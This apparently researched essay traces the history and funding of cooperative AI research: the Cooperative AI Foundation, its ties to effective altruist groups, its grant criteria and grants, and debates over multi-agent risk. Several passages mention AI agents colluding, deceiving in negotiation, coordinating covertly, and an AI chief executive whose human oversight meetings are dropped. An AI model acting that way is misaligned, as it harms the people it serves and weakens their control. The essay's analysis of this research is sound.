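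They respond with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill mostly cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They admit that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth between parties. For destructive threats, they rely instead on deterrence, and note that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much more careful with each other.

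This is the weakest part of the paper, at least for a reader who worries about s-risks. Deterrence may hold for decades, but the worst outcome depends on the one occasion when it fails, so an argument about average effects is little help in judging that risk. But Dafoe and colleagues also suggest a more cautious approach, which is to look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. For instance, contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than devices that let one party bind itself unilaterally.

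### Did the paper rest on effective altruist premises?

Dafoe and colleagues make the case for cooperative AI by appealing to traffic, trade, climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic, which had killed millions of people. A reader could accept this case while rejecting longtermism and thinking human extinction very unlikely.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that the stakes are high, that machine learning researchers have underexplored the area, and that recent advances make it a good time to start. This resembles effective altruism's three tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability, but scientists who want more attention for their subject usually argue in much the same way. Dafoe and colleagues also say that early work is more valuable because AI systems already in use may lock in poor arrangements. This is somewhat stronger evidence of the movement's influence, because Greaves and MacAskill's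 case for longtermism also depends on conditions that persist once the world has reached them. However, Dafoe and colleagues could equally have got the point from economists who study technical standards.

The movement is more visible among the people who advised on the paper. The authors thank Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for their input, and give special thanks to Toby Ord. They also thank DeepMind's Multi-Agent team and many researchers with no obvious tie to effective altruism. The acknowledgements don't show what changed as a result of anyone's input.

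### A foundation with $15 million

In May 2021 the idea reached a much larger audience through *Cooperative AI*, a commentary in *Nature*. Two of its six authors, the Toronto law professor Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, were new to the project. Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield and colleagues (2021) wrote that AI systems dealt with billions of people every day but had little understanding of them. They also held that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The case for a dedicated fund depends heavily on that claim, because the money would have little counterfactual impact if ordinary research would produce cooperative machines anyway.

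The commentary also announced a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). CERR, a Swiss nonprofit that started in 2019, was later renamed Polaris Ventures and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. It had assets of about $200 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. CAIF's first web page listed five proposed trustees.

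| Proposed trustee | Position in 2021 | Other connection |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder of GovAI | Lead author of *Open Problems* and the *Nature* commentary |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Co-author of the commentary |
| Gillian Hadfield | Law professor at Toronto, adviser to OpenAI | Co-author of the commentary |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | CERR also invested in Anthropic |
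| Ruairí Donnelly | President of CERR | Chair of CLR's board |

Donnelly had been chief of staff at the cryptocurrency firms Alameda Research and FTX, according to *Speakers*, a 2021 page from the Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference. The same page identifies Clifton as CAIF's interim director.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was involved in almost every step. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that CERR made the $15 million commitment partly on CLR's recommendation. Three CLR employees then formed the team that set up CAIF, and Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had held a CLR fellowship that year, joined them. CERR also funded so much of CLR's own work that CLR expected serious difficulties without that money.

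Donnelly thus led the donor, chaired the board of the group that advised the donor, and was in line to become a trustee of the charity that received the money. Such an arrangement lets people act quickly but leaves few of them in a position to object. CLR's staff were satisfied with the rigour of their recommendations to CERR, but admitted that they had mostly considered opportunities they heard about through their network instead of surveying the options systematically.

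### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

CERR committed a further $3 million in September 2021, this time to Carnegie Mellon University for a Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation added $500,000, its first major grant, according to its *Announcements*. The lab was to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on getting them to cooperate.

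Conitzer had made his name well outside effective altruism, with work such as algorithms for deciding where to place scarce security resources, but he already had ties to CLR. At the NeurIPS workshop in 2020, he and Caspar Oesterheld, whose earlier writings had informed Clifton's agenda, presented a paper on "safe Pareto improvements". In the paper, people who let software agents negotiate for them change the agents' instructions in a way that is sure to leave no owner worse off, even if nobody can predict how the negotiation will go. A surrogate goal works on a similar principle, since it leaves the bargaining much as it was and makes a failed threat less harmful. The paper turned an idea about preventing astronomical suffering into a theorem that any game theorist could assess.

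The laboratory also matched what the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had been looking for. In December 2020 CLR wrote that it wanted to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners". It was talking to several universities about an academic institute, possibly on decision theory and AI, because a university's name would attract researchers whom a small charity could not. Nine months later CERR was funding such a place, although the match alone doesn't prove that those talks led to it.

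### Two reasons for the same research

The Cooperative AI Foundation's public mission is to support research that makes advanced AI systems better at cooperating, to everyone's benefit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes CLR's goal as preventing futures in which a large share of all sentient beings live in intense misery. This goal covers animals and perhaps digital minds as well as people, but it leaves out most of the ordinary benefits of cooperation.

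Much research serves both purposes, but some projects would serve mainly one. A method that helps two shopping assistants agree on a price more quickly would benefit humanity a little and do almost nothing to reduce s-risks. An economist might consider work on how an AI system should respond to blackmail a curiosity, while CLR would make it one of its top priorities.

It seems more likely that people with different aims agreed on what to fund than that CAIF's wording was a cover for CLR's s-risk mission. CLR described its part in founding CAIF in a public report that opens with that mission, which suggests it wasn't hiding its motive. Horvitz, Hadfield and the DeepMind authors had also given their own reasons for the research. The suspicion has some basis, though, because CLR had already kept "suffering" out of its name and followed guidelines, written with a member of Open Philanthropy's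 staff, on how to discuss pessimistic views of the far future. In its 2022 review, CLR said it is careful about how it communicates on s-risks.

Each community also classifies the subject differently. EA Forum's *Cooperative AI* presents it as part of AI safety, aimed at existential risks from failures of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues place most of AI alignment outside the field. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should serve a particular person, while cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems between parties whose interests all count.

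### Who started it?

The participants tend to credit their own side. GovAI says on its web page for the paper by Dafoe and colleagues that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation", and it repeated this in its report on 2021. In 2022 CLR wrote that it had helped to build up the field. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, praised the *Nature* commentary as the work of "Thore [Graepel] & team and collaborators", in a tweet that the site upcarta reproduces.

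These accounts are compatible, but GovAI's is incomplete because it leaves out the advisers who recommended the grant that endowed the foundation and then did much of the work of setting it up. GovAI was also not a neutral source, since Dafoe founded it and CERR was one of its funders by 2021. The paper probably did lead to the foundation in that it supplied a name, a list of problems and authors whom other scientists respected. Without it, a group of about ten people concerned with s-risks would have struggled to recruit Microsoft's chief scientist.

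The dates suggest that neither side simply copied the other. *Open Problems* was first drafted five months before Clifton's agenda was published, but the Effective Altruism Foundation was already studying bargaining before that draft existed. The two sides may have shared drafts or talked earlier. They were openly working together by November 2021, when Dafoe, Clifton and four others published a paper on what happens when AI agents are all willing to cooperate but disagree about which deal is fair.

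Effective altruists therefore did not start the research, and DeepMind would very likely have gone on studying social dilemmas without them. Their money mattered more to the field's institutions. No other donor is known to have offered to endow a charity for cooperative AI in 2021, though a field with backers at DeepMind and Microsoft might have found a donor later.

It is less clear who first thought of a foundation. In its December 2020 plans, CLR mentioned a possible machine learning laboratory and an academic institute, but no new grantmaking charity. It did say that CERR would soon announce its work. The idea may have come from CERR, CLR's staff or Dafoe in the months before the commentary appeared.

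## How do effective altruist ideas affect which cooperative AI research gets funded?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) publishes both its rules for choosing research and a list of its grants. The rules draw substantially on effective altruism, but at least until 2025, the grants look much more like ordinary academic research.

### What CAIF looks for

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says on its mission page that it judges research by importance, neglectedness and tractability, as a growing number of philanthropic organisations do. It acknowledges that academics often use other standards. A result may be important to specialists because it settles a question in their field, but CAIF gives it top priority only if it would also help people build more cooperative AI systems. When several groups are racing to solve the same problem, CAIF sees less reason to fund one of them, because somebody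 will probably solve it anyway.

CAIF publishes no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how much this can change a ranking. Suppose a brilliant study would produce 10 units of benefit, but there is a 90% chance that another group will soon do the same work. Funding it adds 1 unit on average. Funding a duller study worth 4 units, with only a 25% chance that anyone else will do it, adds 3. CAIF would therefore do better to fund the duller study, even though a journal would prefer to publish the brilliant one.

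The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also wants improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would have been unlikely without its support. An early version of its mission statement already included this rule.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness as its *Assessment Criteria*. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), sets more specific conditions. CAIF thinks the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, so it is much less likely to fund work on agents with the same objectives. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also prefers research with a clear path to very large-scale benefits over narrow applications, and gives the coordination of self-driving cars as an example of a narrow one.

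The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* are stricter. CAIF says it does not expect to fund any work on fully cooperative settings, or on methods in which agents share rewards. It wants methods that still work when each agent pursues its own goals, since in practice nobody will control how every agent is built. Applicants must also explain why their results should hold for much more advanced systems.

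These rules are narrower than the agenda that gave the field its name. Dafoe and colleagues recognized that cooperation problems vary in how much the parties' interests conflict, and they included problems at both ends of that range. In 2025, a researcher studying their example of a self-driving car in traffic would have had trouble getting money from the foundation that their paper helped to create.

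### Four invented proposals

The table shows how four imaginary proposals would probably fare.

| Proposal | Do interests partly conflict? | Very large benefit? | Would others pay for it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots with one shared score learn not to block each other | No | No | Yes, warehouse companies | Fails |
| A personal assistant learns to follow its owner's wishes more closely | Out of scope, as it involves one AI and one person | Possibly | Yes, AI companies | Fails |
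| Self-driving cars from rival firms bargain over who crosses first | Yes | No | Probably, carmakers | Fails unless rewritten |
| AI agents advising two hostile governments check each other's promises in ceasefire talks | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Passes if the risks are acceptable |

The warehouse proposal fails no matter how good the science is, because one company owns all the robots and can give them the same goal. No robot then has a reason to refuse to cooperate with the others.

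The personal assistant might well appeal to an AI safety funder such as Open Philanthropy, since getting a machine to do what its user wants is a central problem in AI safety. CAIF's rule against funding it keeps the foundation to its own subject and away from work that other funders already support, so the rule doesn't come from effective altruism in general.

The car proposal could still qualify for funding. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, a guide to one of its research areas, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says it does not expect to fund work on self-driving cars, social media dynamics or market efficiency, except when researchers use such a setting as a test case for general conclusions. The team could study the crossing as a bargaining problem among many rivals and show that the method also works elsewhere, such as in climate negotiations. They might write much of the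 same code but would choose different experiments.

The ceasefire proposal does well because armed conflict is on CAIF's list of high-stakes problems, along with climate change and large-scale democracy. The team would still need to show that results from a simple model apply to capable agents, and to address the danger that a tool for making promises believable would also make ultimatums believable. If two well-funded laboratories were about to publish the same method, it would be much harder to argue that the work is neglected.

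Effective altruist reasoning most affects the ranking of the car proposal. A transport ministry might rank it first because it could reduce accidents within a few years. CAIF would rank it below a ceasefire tool that may never be used, because carmakers have money and a war can kill far more people.

### Where the grants went

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed ten research grants worth about $2.5 million in total, all to university researchers. By July 2025, it had added five more, worth roughly $570,000 in total, and said it had yet to publish another four (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

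| Recipient | Grant | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed by December 2024** | | |
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Game theory for advanced AI agents |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that learn while others are learning |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | A contest in cooperating with unfamiliar partners |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Steering how an opponent learns |
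| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining intentions, including shared ones |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | How cooperation arises in large groups |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders that commit to a strategy |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | AI that serves a group whose members disagree |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
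| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| **Added by July 2025** | | |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new partners |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI agents acquire goals such as spite |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | Measuring the ability to coerce |
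| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | Help for humanitarian negotiators |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Security risks when AI agents interact |

Most of the first ten grants seem to have supported work on subjects the researchers already knew. The Stanford project built on earlier models of how people judge causes. Halpern had spent decades on how agents reason about each other's knowledge, and Procaccia was already known for work on voting rules. The contest at MIT used an existing set of test games, plus some new ones written for it. At Oxford, the grant paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Foerster's new laboratory, Schroeder de Witt, who already worked mainly on learning among several agents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement.

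A grant can matter without changing a researcher's field. The Oxford laboratory grew faster because of its grant, and without his, Procaccia might have studied committees instead of AI systems. But a list of awards can't show what the recipients would have done without the money.

The five later grants are closer to the interests of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose staff helped to set up CAIF. Three of them deal with spite, coercion and threats to peace, and one of those three went to CLR. The change may reflect CLR's influence, but the three grants were worth only about $200,000 in total. They also came after CAIF had published a more precise list of what it wanted, so applicants may have been responding to that list.

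The recipients are also close to the foundation. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques are among its advisers, and Khan is an affiliate. Grants to them and their colleagues made up nearly half the money awarded by December 2024, although some may have become advisers after receiving their grants. Jesse Clifton, formerly CLR's research director, was one of six trustees by late 2025 and worked as a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, which endowed CAIF. The field is young and has few experts, so the people best able to judge a proposal are often applying for grants themselves. CAIF allows advisers and affiliates to apply, and gives outside reviewers an important part in assessing their proposals.

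### Why CAIF couldn't spend its budget

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its scope as broad as it could and held four rounds of applications. It funded three proposals for about £660,000, less than half of its grant budget for the year. All three had to meet conditions or be revised first. According to CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), a large majority of the applications were out of scope, and many of the others didn't match its priorities.

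CAIF's standards limited its grantmaking more than its money did. In 2024, it rejected decent proposals it could afford to fund, preferring to keep the money.

CAIF blamed itself for explaining its priorities badly. That is probably part of the reason, but academics may also have been interested in other problems. If so, CAIF had not yet done much to reshape the field, though it was trying to get work the field would not have produced by itself.

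The changes for 2025 gave CAIF more control over what it funded. Applicants had to choose from a list of research areas, and those who passed the first stage received comments and could revise their plans. CAIF also moved the final recommendations from a committee of outside advisers to its own staff. It had used the advisers partly to avoid the bias that can arise when a few people hold all the power, but they were busy and the committee's members changed from round to round. Staff can apply a strategy more consistently, but its blind spots will also affect decisions more consistently, though advisers can still make their own recommendations.

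CAIF may have more influence over students than over professors. Halpern would have gone on studying intention without the $123,682, but a doctoral student has yet to choose a subject. The foundation chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants in its first round (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). A year later it chose 14 from 240, one of whom will study how AI agents coordinate covertly (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). CAIF also pays for places on MATS, a mentoring programme that brings people into AI safety, and on a similar fellowship called PIBBSS. One PIBBSS fellow, mentored by Edward Hughes, a co-author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, studies how norms of cooperation evolve among language models (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025, *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*).

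### Can research favour agreements over threats?

CAIF's most distinctive rule is to seek differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than those that can also do harm. The usual example, which CAIF uses in its online course, is that fewer people die on the roads if seat belts arrive before fast cars. It is much harder to identify which capabilities should come first in cooperative AI.

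Binding commitments can make possible a trade that would otherwise fail. Suppose agent A offers to sell some data to agent B for $60. The data would cost A $30 to prepare and are worth $80 to B. If B has to pay first and A could keep the money without delivering, B will refuse. A device that binds A to deliver makes the sale possible and leaves the two $50 better off in total.

Now suppose A threatens to sabotage B's computers unless B pays $40. The sabotage would cost B $95 and A $5. Without the device, B can ignore the threat, because A would only lose money by carrying it out. If A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B has a reason to pay. But if B has already bound itself never to pay, A carries out the sabotage and together they lose $100.

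Over nine sales and one failed threat, the device does $350 of good. If the sabotage would destroy $1,000 instead of $100, the device does $550 of harm. Whether the device is worth using therefore depends on how common threats are and, above all, on how bad the worst one is. Someone concerned with s-risks thinks the worst threat could do enormous harm, and so may reject a tool that an economist would welcome.

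CLR's staff began working out what differential progress on cooperation would mean in 2021. Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, presented an early attempt to define and measure it at a seminar in March 2022. They wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) that CAIF should focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". CAIF's mission page similarly defines a capability as cooperative if it increases welfare in a wide range of environments.

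This definition leaves open which environments to include and how much weight to give a rare disaster. In the example above, nine encounters out of ten go well, which might count as a wide range. Few other capabilities are purely beneficial either. The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes in *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, that essentially every capability that gives influence over others is dual-use. It also concedes that it is not yet clear what differential progress in cooperative AI would look like.

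The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) therefore adopted the rule before anyone knew how to apply it. In 2025 it made the problem a research topic. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of CAIF's two high-priority areas, invites researchers to find out whether, and how far, differential development is possible. Hatz's project at Uppsala on measuring coercive capabilities addresses part of this question.

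Until there is an answer, people have to use their judgement. The course advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a direction or publish, to err on the side of caution and to consult "safety-oriented peers". In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asks for secure ways for agents to make commitments and contracts. It also warns that it will turn down work whose risks outweigh its benefits, and names methods for steering how other agents learn as a particular concern. CAIF had earlier funded research on such methods at Oxford and University College London. Without an agreed measure, the outcome depends on who weighs the risks, so the moral views of CAIF's staff and advisers probably have the most room to affect a decision here.

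One way around the difficulty is to study what an AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. An agent might be able to make threats but have no inclination to. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* describes the other high-priority area of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which covers tendencies such as spite, vengefulness and a sense of fairness. CAIF isn't looking for pure altruism, because others would exploit an agent that always gives way and hardly anyone would deploy it. CAIF's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025) proposed measuring these tendencies separately instead of scoring cooperative behaviour as a whole. Spite is a good candidate for reduction, since it is hard to think of a setting where it helps everyone. A readiness to punish is more ambiguous because it can protect an agreement or start a feud.

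The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy that it wants to understand and "control" cooperation between AI systems. It said it deliberately avoided the word "encourage" because such cooperation can be undesirable.

*Cooperative AI*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, partly defends work on dual-use skills by arguing that others are developing them anyway, so cooperative AI researchers should study them and try to promote the beneficial uses. This is plausible for negotiation by language models, which companies want to sell. It is less plausible for specialised commitment devices, which a small group of researchers might be the first to get working. The argument also creates a problem for CAIF, because a skill that companies will develop regardless of its grants does not meet CAIF's own standard of neglectedness.

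### An ordinary charity or a moral outlook?

Any charity with a mission does much of this. A cancer charity turns down excellent research on heart disease without being accused of distorting medicine. Many funders also avoid paying for work that companies would fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 funding call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others, included among its criteria whether commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem. The foundation may have adopted neglectedness as a criterion through effective altruism, but a funder can get a similar rule from introductory economics.

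The preference for very large effects is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a team wants to build an AI tool that helps the farmers in one valley share irrigation water. The farmers' interests partly conflict, no company would make money from the tool, and the project could probably succeed. It meets all of CAIF's criteria except scale, so it would struggle to get funding unless the team could show that the method applies to much larger disputes. A funder who only wanted machines to help people cooperate would have no reason to reject the project. The reason to reject it comes from comparing the farmers with everyone else the money could help, which is how effective altruists compare causes.

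That preference doesn't require longtermism, since people who care only about those alive today can agree that war and climate change matter more than one valley's water. Longtermism and concern about s-risks are more visible in the 10-to-20-year horizon, the emphasis on systems that don't exist yet and the special interest in severe conflict. But one can justify each of the first ten grants without either view.

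The rules therefore reflect a moral outlook, but the record up to 2024 gives only weak evidence that this outlook changed what researchers studied. A cancer charity is also one of many medical funders, whereas a researcher CAIF turns down may have few other sources of money for cooperative AI, so the same rules would have less effect in a field with many such foundations.

CAIF's correspondence with applicants would probably provide better evidence. Every proposal it funded in 2024 had conditions or revisions, so the correspondence would show what the foundation asked for. Requests for a better control group would suggest ordinary scientific review, while requests to replace a traffic example with a military one would suggest steering. CAIF could also ask reviewers with no ties to effective altruism to rank a sample of old proposals without knowing the original decisions. If they agreed with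 CAIF about the quality of the science but chose different proposals to fund, the difference would roughly measure how much effective altruist ideas affect funding.

Finding out whether the grants changed the research itself would take longer. As with MATS, it would help to compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, but CAIF has made too few grants for a reliable comparison. Tilli also writes that it is too early to judge the long-term impact of many of the grants. The doctoral fellowships have more applicants, so studying them may give an answer sooner.

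## Did the movement lead AI safety to neglect problems with many AI systems?

Effective altruists fund research on how AI systems interact. In 2021, however, the mathematician Andrew Critch argued in a LessWrong post, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, that effective altruists and rationalists had become biased against thinking about this subject and about power in general. Critch knew these communities from his earlier work as a research fellow at MIRI and from volunteering for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

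### One overseer or many

Critch had set out the underlying argument a year earlier with David Krueger, a researcher at the AI institute Mila in Montreal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examines how technical research could make human extinction less likely. It sorts 29 research directions by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. The examples below are invented.

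| Who instructs whom | Example | Research directions |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | A trader tells a program which shares to buy | 12 |
| One person, several systems | The trader uses one program to find deals and another to check them | 8 |
| Several people, one system | Business partners share a program but disagree about how much risk to take | 5 |
| Several people, several systems | Rival firms' programs trade with each other | 4 |

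According to Critch and Krueger, much of the technical work on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on one person and one system. That is a natural place to start, because it is hard to get a machine to do what even one person wants. But they doubted that there would be only one of each for long. If someone builds a powerful system that obeys its owner, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its builders may disagree about how to use it. The builders can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to match it. Critch and Krueger call this expectation of many people and many systems the "multiplicity thesis".

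Critch and Krueger were less sure that anyone needs technical solutions in advance. Governments and companies may manage such systems through ordinary agreements. In 1987, for example, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But events could also move too fast for diplomacy. On 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash that none of the firms had intended. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, and they recommend research on many-sided problems as a precaution. They chose their 29 research directions for variety and didn't rank them, so the four in the last row are weak evidence of their priorities.

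### How Critch explained the neglect

Critch found it harder to interest LessWrong's readers in these problems than to interest AI researchers who cared about ethics but had no ties to the movement. He thought the community's history explained this.

In 2015 MIRI published a research agenda on making one AI serve one overseer, which was the simplest case worth studying. Some prominent AI researchers at the time dismissed the worry that a powerful AI could go wrong at all. Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's supporters therefore had to defend this basic concern, and Critch suspects that in doing so they also over-defended the picture of one AI and one overseer.

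Leading rationalists had also deliberately kept quiet about competition. They feared that if they discussed whose values a powerful AI would serve, companies and governments would start fighting over the answer. Critch admits that he sometimes did the same. As a graduate student, he also grew tired of people who responded to warnings about extinction by asking who would decide how safe AI should be, and he learned to resist such questions. Around 2015 he decided that the questions mattered, and he then met the same resistance from others.

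A dislike of politics may have made this worse. "Politics is the Mind-Killer", one of the posts LessWrong writers cite most, warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Readers who doubt their own judgement may avoid the subject, though the post doesn't tell them to, and never get any practice at discussing it. People who enjoy politics may also find the community a poor fit and leave.

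In a reply to his critics, Critch added fear of manipulation as an explanation for the neglect. He distinguished between thinking about how power works, working out what to do about it, and doing it. He believes many people in the community are so afraid of manipulation that they recoil from anyone who acts to gain or shift power. He thinks this aversion then spreads to thinking about how power works, and they come to rely on one obedient AI to save the world.

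Critch himself labels much of this as personal experience or speculation. His account of the deliberate silence has the best support, because he took part in it. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who recalled that he "had to fight" for a sense of common purpose whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?" The evidence on politics is weaker. Critch counted 32 well-rated posts that cite the essay, but people can cite an essay without changing what they study.

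### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's safety team, objected in the comments that Critch was treating two activities as one. If two countries are building powerful AI, for example, a researcher might study how they could reach a deal instead of fighting, or might try to help one of them get ahead. Christiano agreed that the community seldom took sides, and said he preferred to look for outcomes that benefit everyone. But he thought the community gave plenty of attention to bargaining and conflict, and that most of the causes on Critch's list explained only why people were reluctant to take sides.

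He supported this with rough guesses that less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2020 concerned situations with several AI systems, compared with 10–20% of the work and discussion among effective altruists and rationalists. The conference accepted 1,898 papers that year, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), so 2% would be about 38. Christiano wrote that he wasn't sure of the community's share but would be surprised if it was below 10%.

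The guesses also measure different things. Christiano's figure for NeurIPS is a share of papers, while his figure for the community covers discussion as well as research and includes topics such as AI that serves several owners. Most authors at NeurIPS were not writing about the dangers of AI, so the community could easily have the higher figure. Critch had originally compared the community with researchers who did care about ethics, and Christiano gave no estimate for them.

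Critch did not dispute the numbers. He agreed that the community thought about these questions more than ordinary AI researchers do, but said that this was the wrong comparison. He was comparing the community with the people who will shape the future, who he said tend to be good at shifting power. He added that he was criticising the average LessWrong reader and the average researcher interested in alignment, not Christiano, who did think about bargaining.

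This answer lets the charge stand but makes it much harder to test, because any group of researchers will probably understand power less well than the people who hold it. Christiano also pointed out that skill at shifting power is a matter of taking sides, and he had already conceded that the community did little of that. Critch offered little evidence about bargaining between AI systems beyond his own experience.

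Other readers suggested explanations that don't involve bias. One was that problems with many parties are harder, so fewer people work on them in any field. One commenter left these problems to GovAI. Another thought both kinds of problem were very important, but only had ideas about how to control a single AI. This division of labour makes sense as long as enough people work on the problems with many parties.

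### Would obedient machines be enough?

Critch and his critics also disagreed about where the danger lies. In another 2021 discussion, Critch imagined a company whose board hands its decisions to an AI chief executive. At first the board meets with the system regularly to correct it, but the meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are dropping theirs. The system warns that without the meetings, its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but they never agree to do it. Eventually the companies invest only in further growth, and nobody looks after what people need to survive.

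Commenters objected that an AI that truly served its owners would not let this happen, so the fault must lie in the individual systems. Critch replied that obedience is a matter of degree. He thought treating a nearly obedient system as perfectly obedient was unsafe, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In his story, each board accepts a slightly less obedient system because of what the other boards are doing. A better way to train a single AI would make that trade-off less tempting but would not end the competition.

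Critch argued that companies already want AI that does what they tell it, so an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how companies or countries could strike bargains. This argument relies on neglectedness, a criterion effective altruism itself uses to choose problems. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems obey. Christiano wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need a great deal of investment. He worried that conversations about alignment too easily turned into arguments over who should have power.

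Later surveys partly support Critch's view of what companies would do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers 61 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It lists safety among many agents as one of three areas with few or no papers. IAPS warned that these areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in. By contrast, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, mostly in the companies' own teams.

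Ordinary commercial incentives could explain that pattern, so it doesn't show that the movement was biased. It also doesn't show where an extra researcher would do the most good, because a problem can remain unsolved even with 500 people working on it.

### Different fears in different wings

Critch's charge is hard to reconcile with the history of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an effective altruist group that was promoting research on bargaining between AI systems before he wrote his post. CLR still works on failures of cooperation between AI systems, along with harmful traits such as spite and sadism in language models.

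CLR probably took up this subject early because of the kind of disaster it fears. Someone who expects the first superintelligent AI to take over and kill everyone has little reason to study how it would bargain, because it would have no equal to bargain with. Someone who worries about s-risks has to think about threats, which involve at least two parties. Christiano remarked that the community's technical beliefs pointed to an unusually "unipolar" world, in which one system or group dominates, though he mostly disagreed with those beliefs. If people neglected bargaining because they expected such a world, they were acting on a forecast that may have been wrong, rather than simply avoiding an uncomfortable subject.

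The wing concerned with s-risks was much smaller. The $15 million that endowed the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was less than a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety by about the end of 2023. Open Philanthropy didn't spend all of that on single systems, but students who entered the field in those years were probably much more likely to learn about one AI and one overseer than about bargaining.

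Critch's charge therefore seems plausible for the circle around MIRI and LessWrong, which he knew best, but too broad for effective altruism as a whole. The movement may have increased the total amount of research on many AI systems while lowering its share of AI safety research. Without the movement, CLR and CAIF would probably not exist, and Critch might never have worked on the subject.

### From a complaint to a list of risks

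In February 2025 CAIF published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what could go wrong when advanced AI systems interact. It describes three kinds of failure, which depend on the systems' goals and on what people want from the systems. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together, as when two dispatch programs send every ambulance to one accident and none to another. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two negotiating agents end up in a damaging standoff. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for example between pricing programs that ought to compete.

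Hammond and colleagues then identify seven factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A seller's agent lies about its lowest price |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through a whole group | Thousands of agents repeat one agent's mistake |
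| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad traits | Customers choose the most ruthless negotiator |
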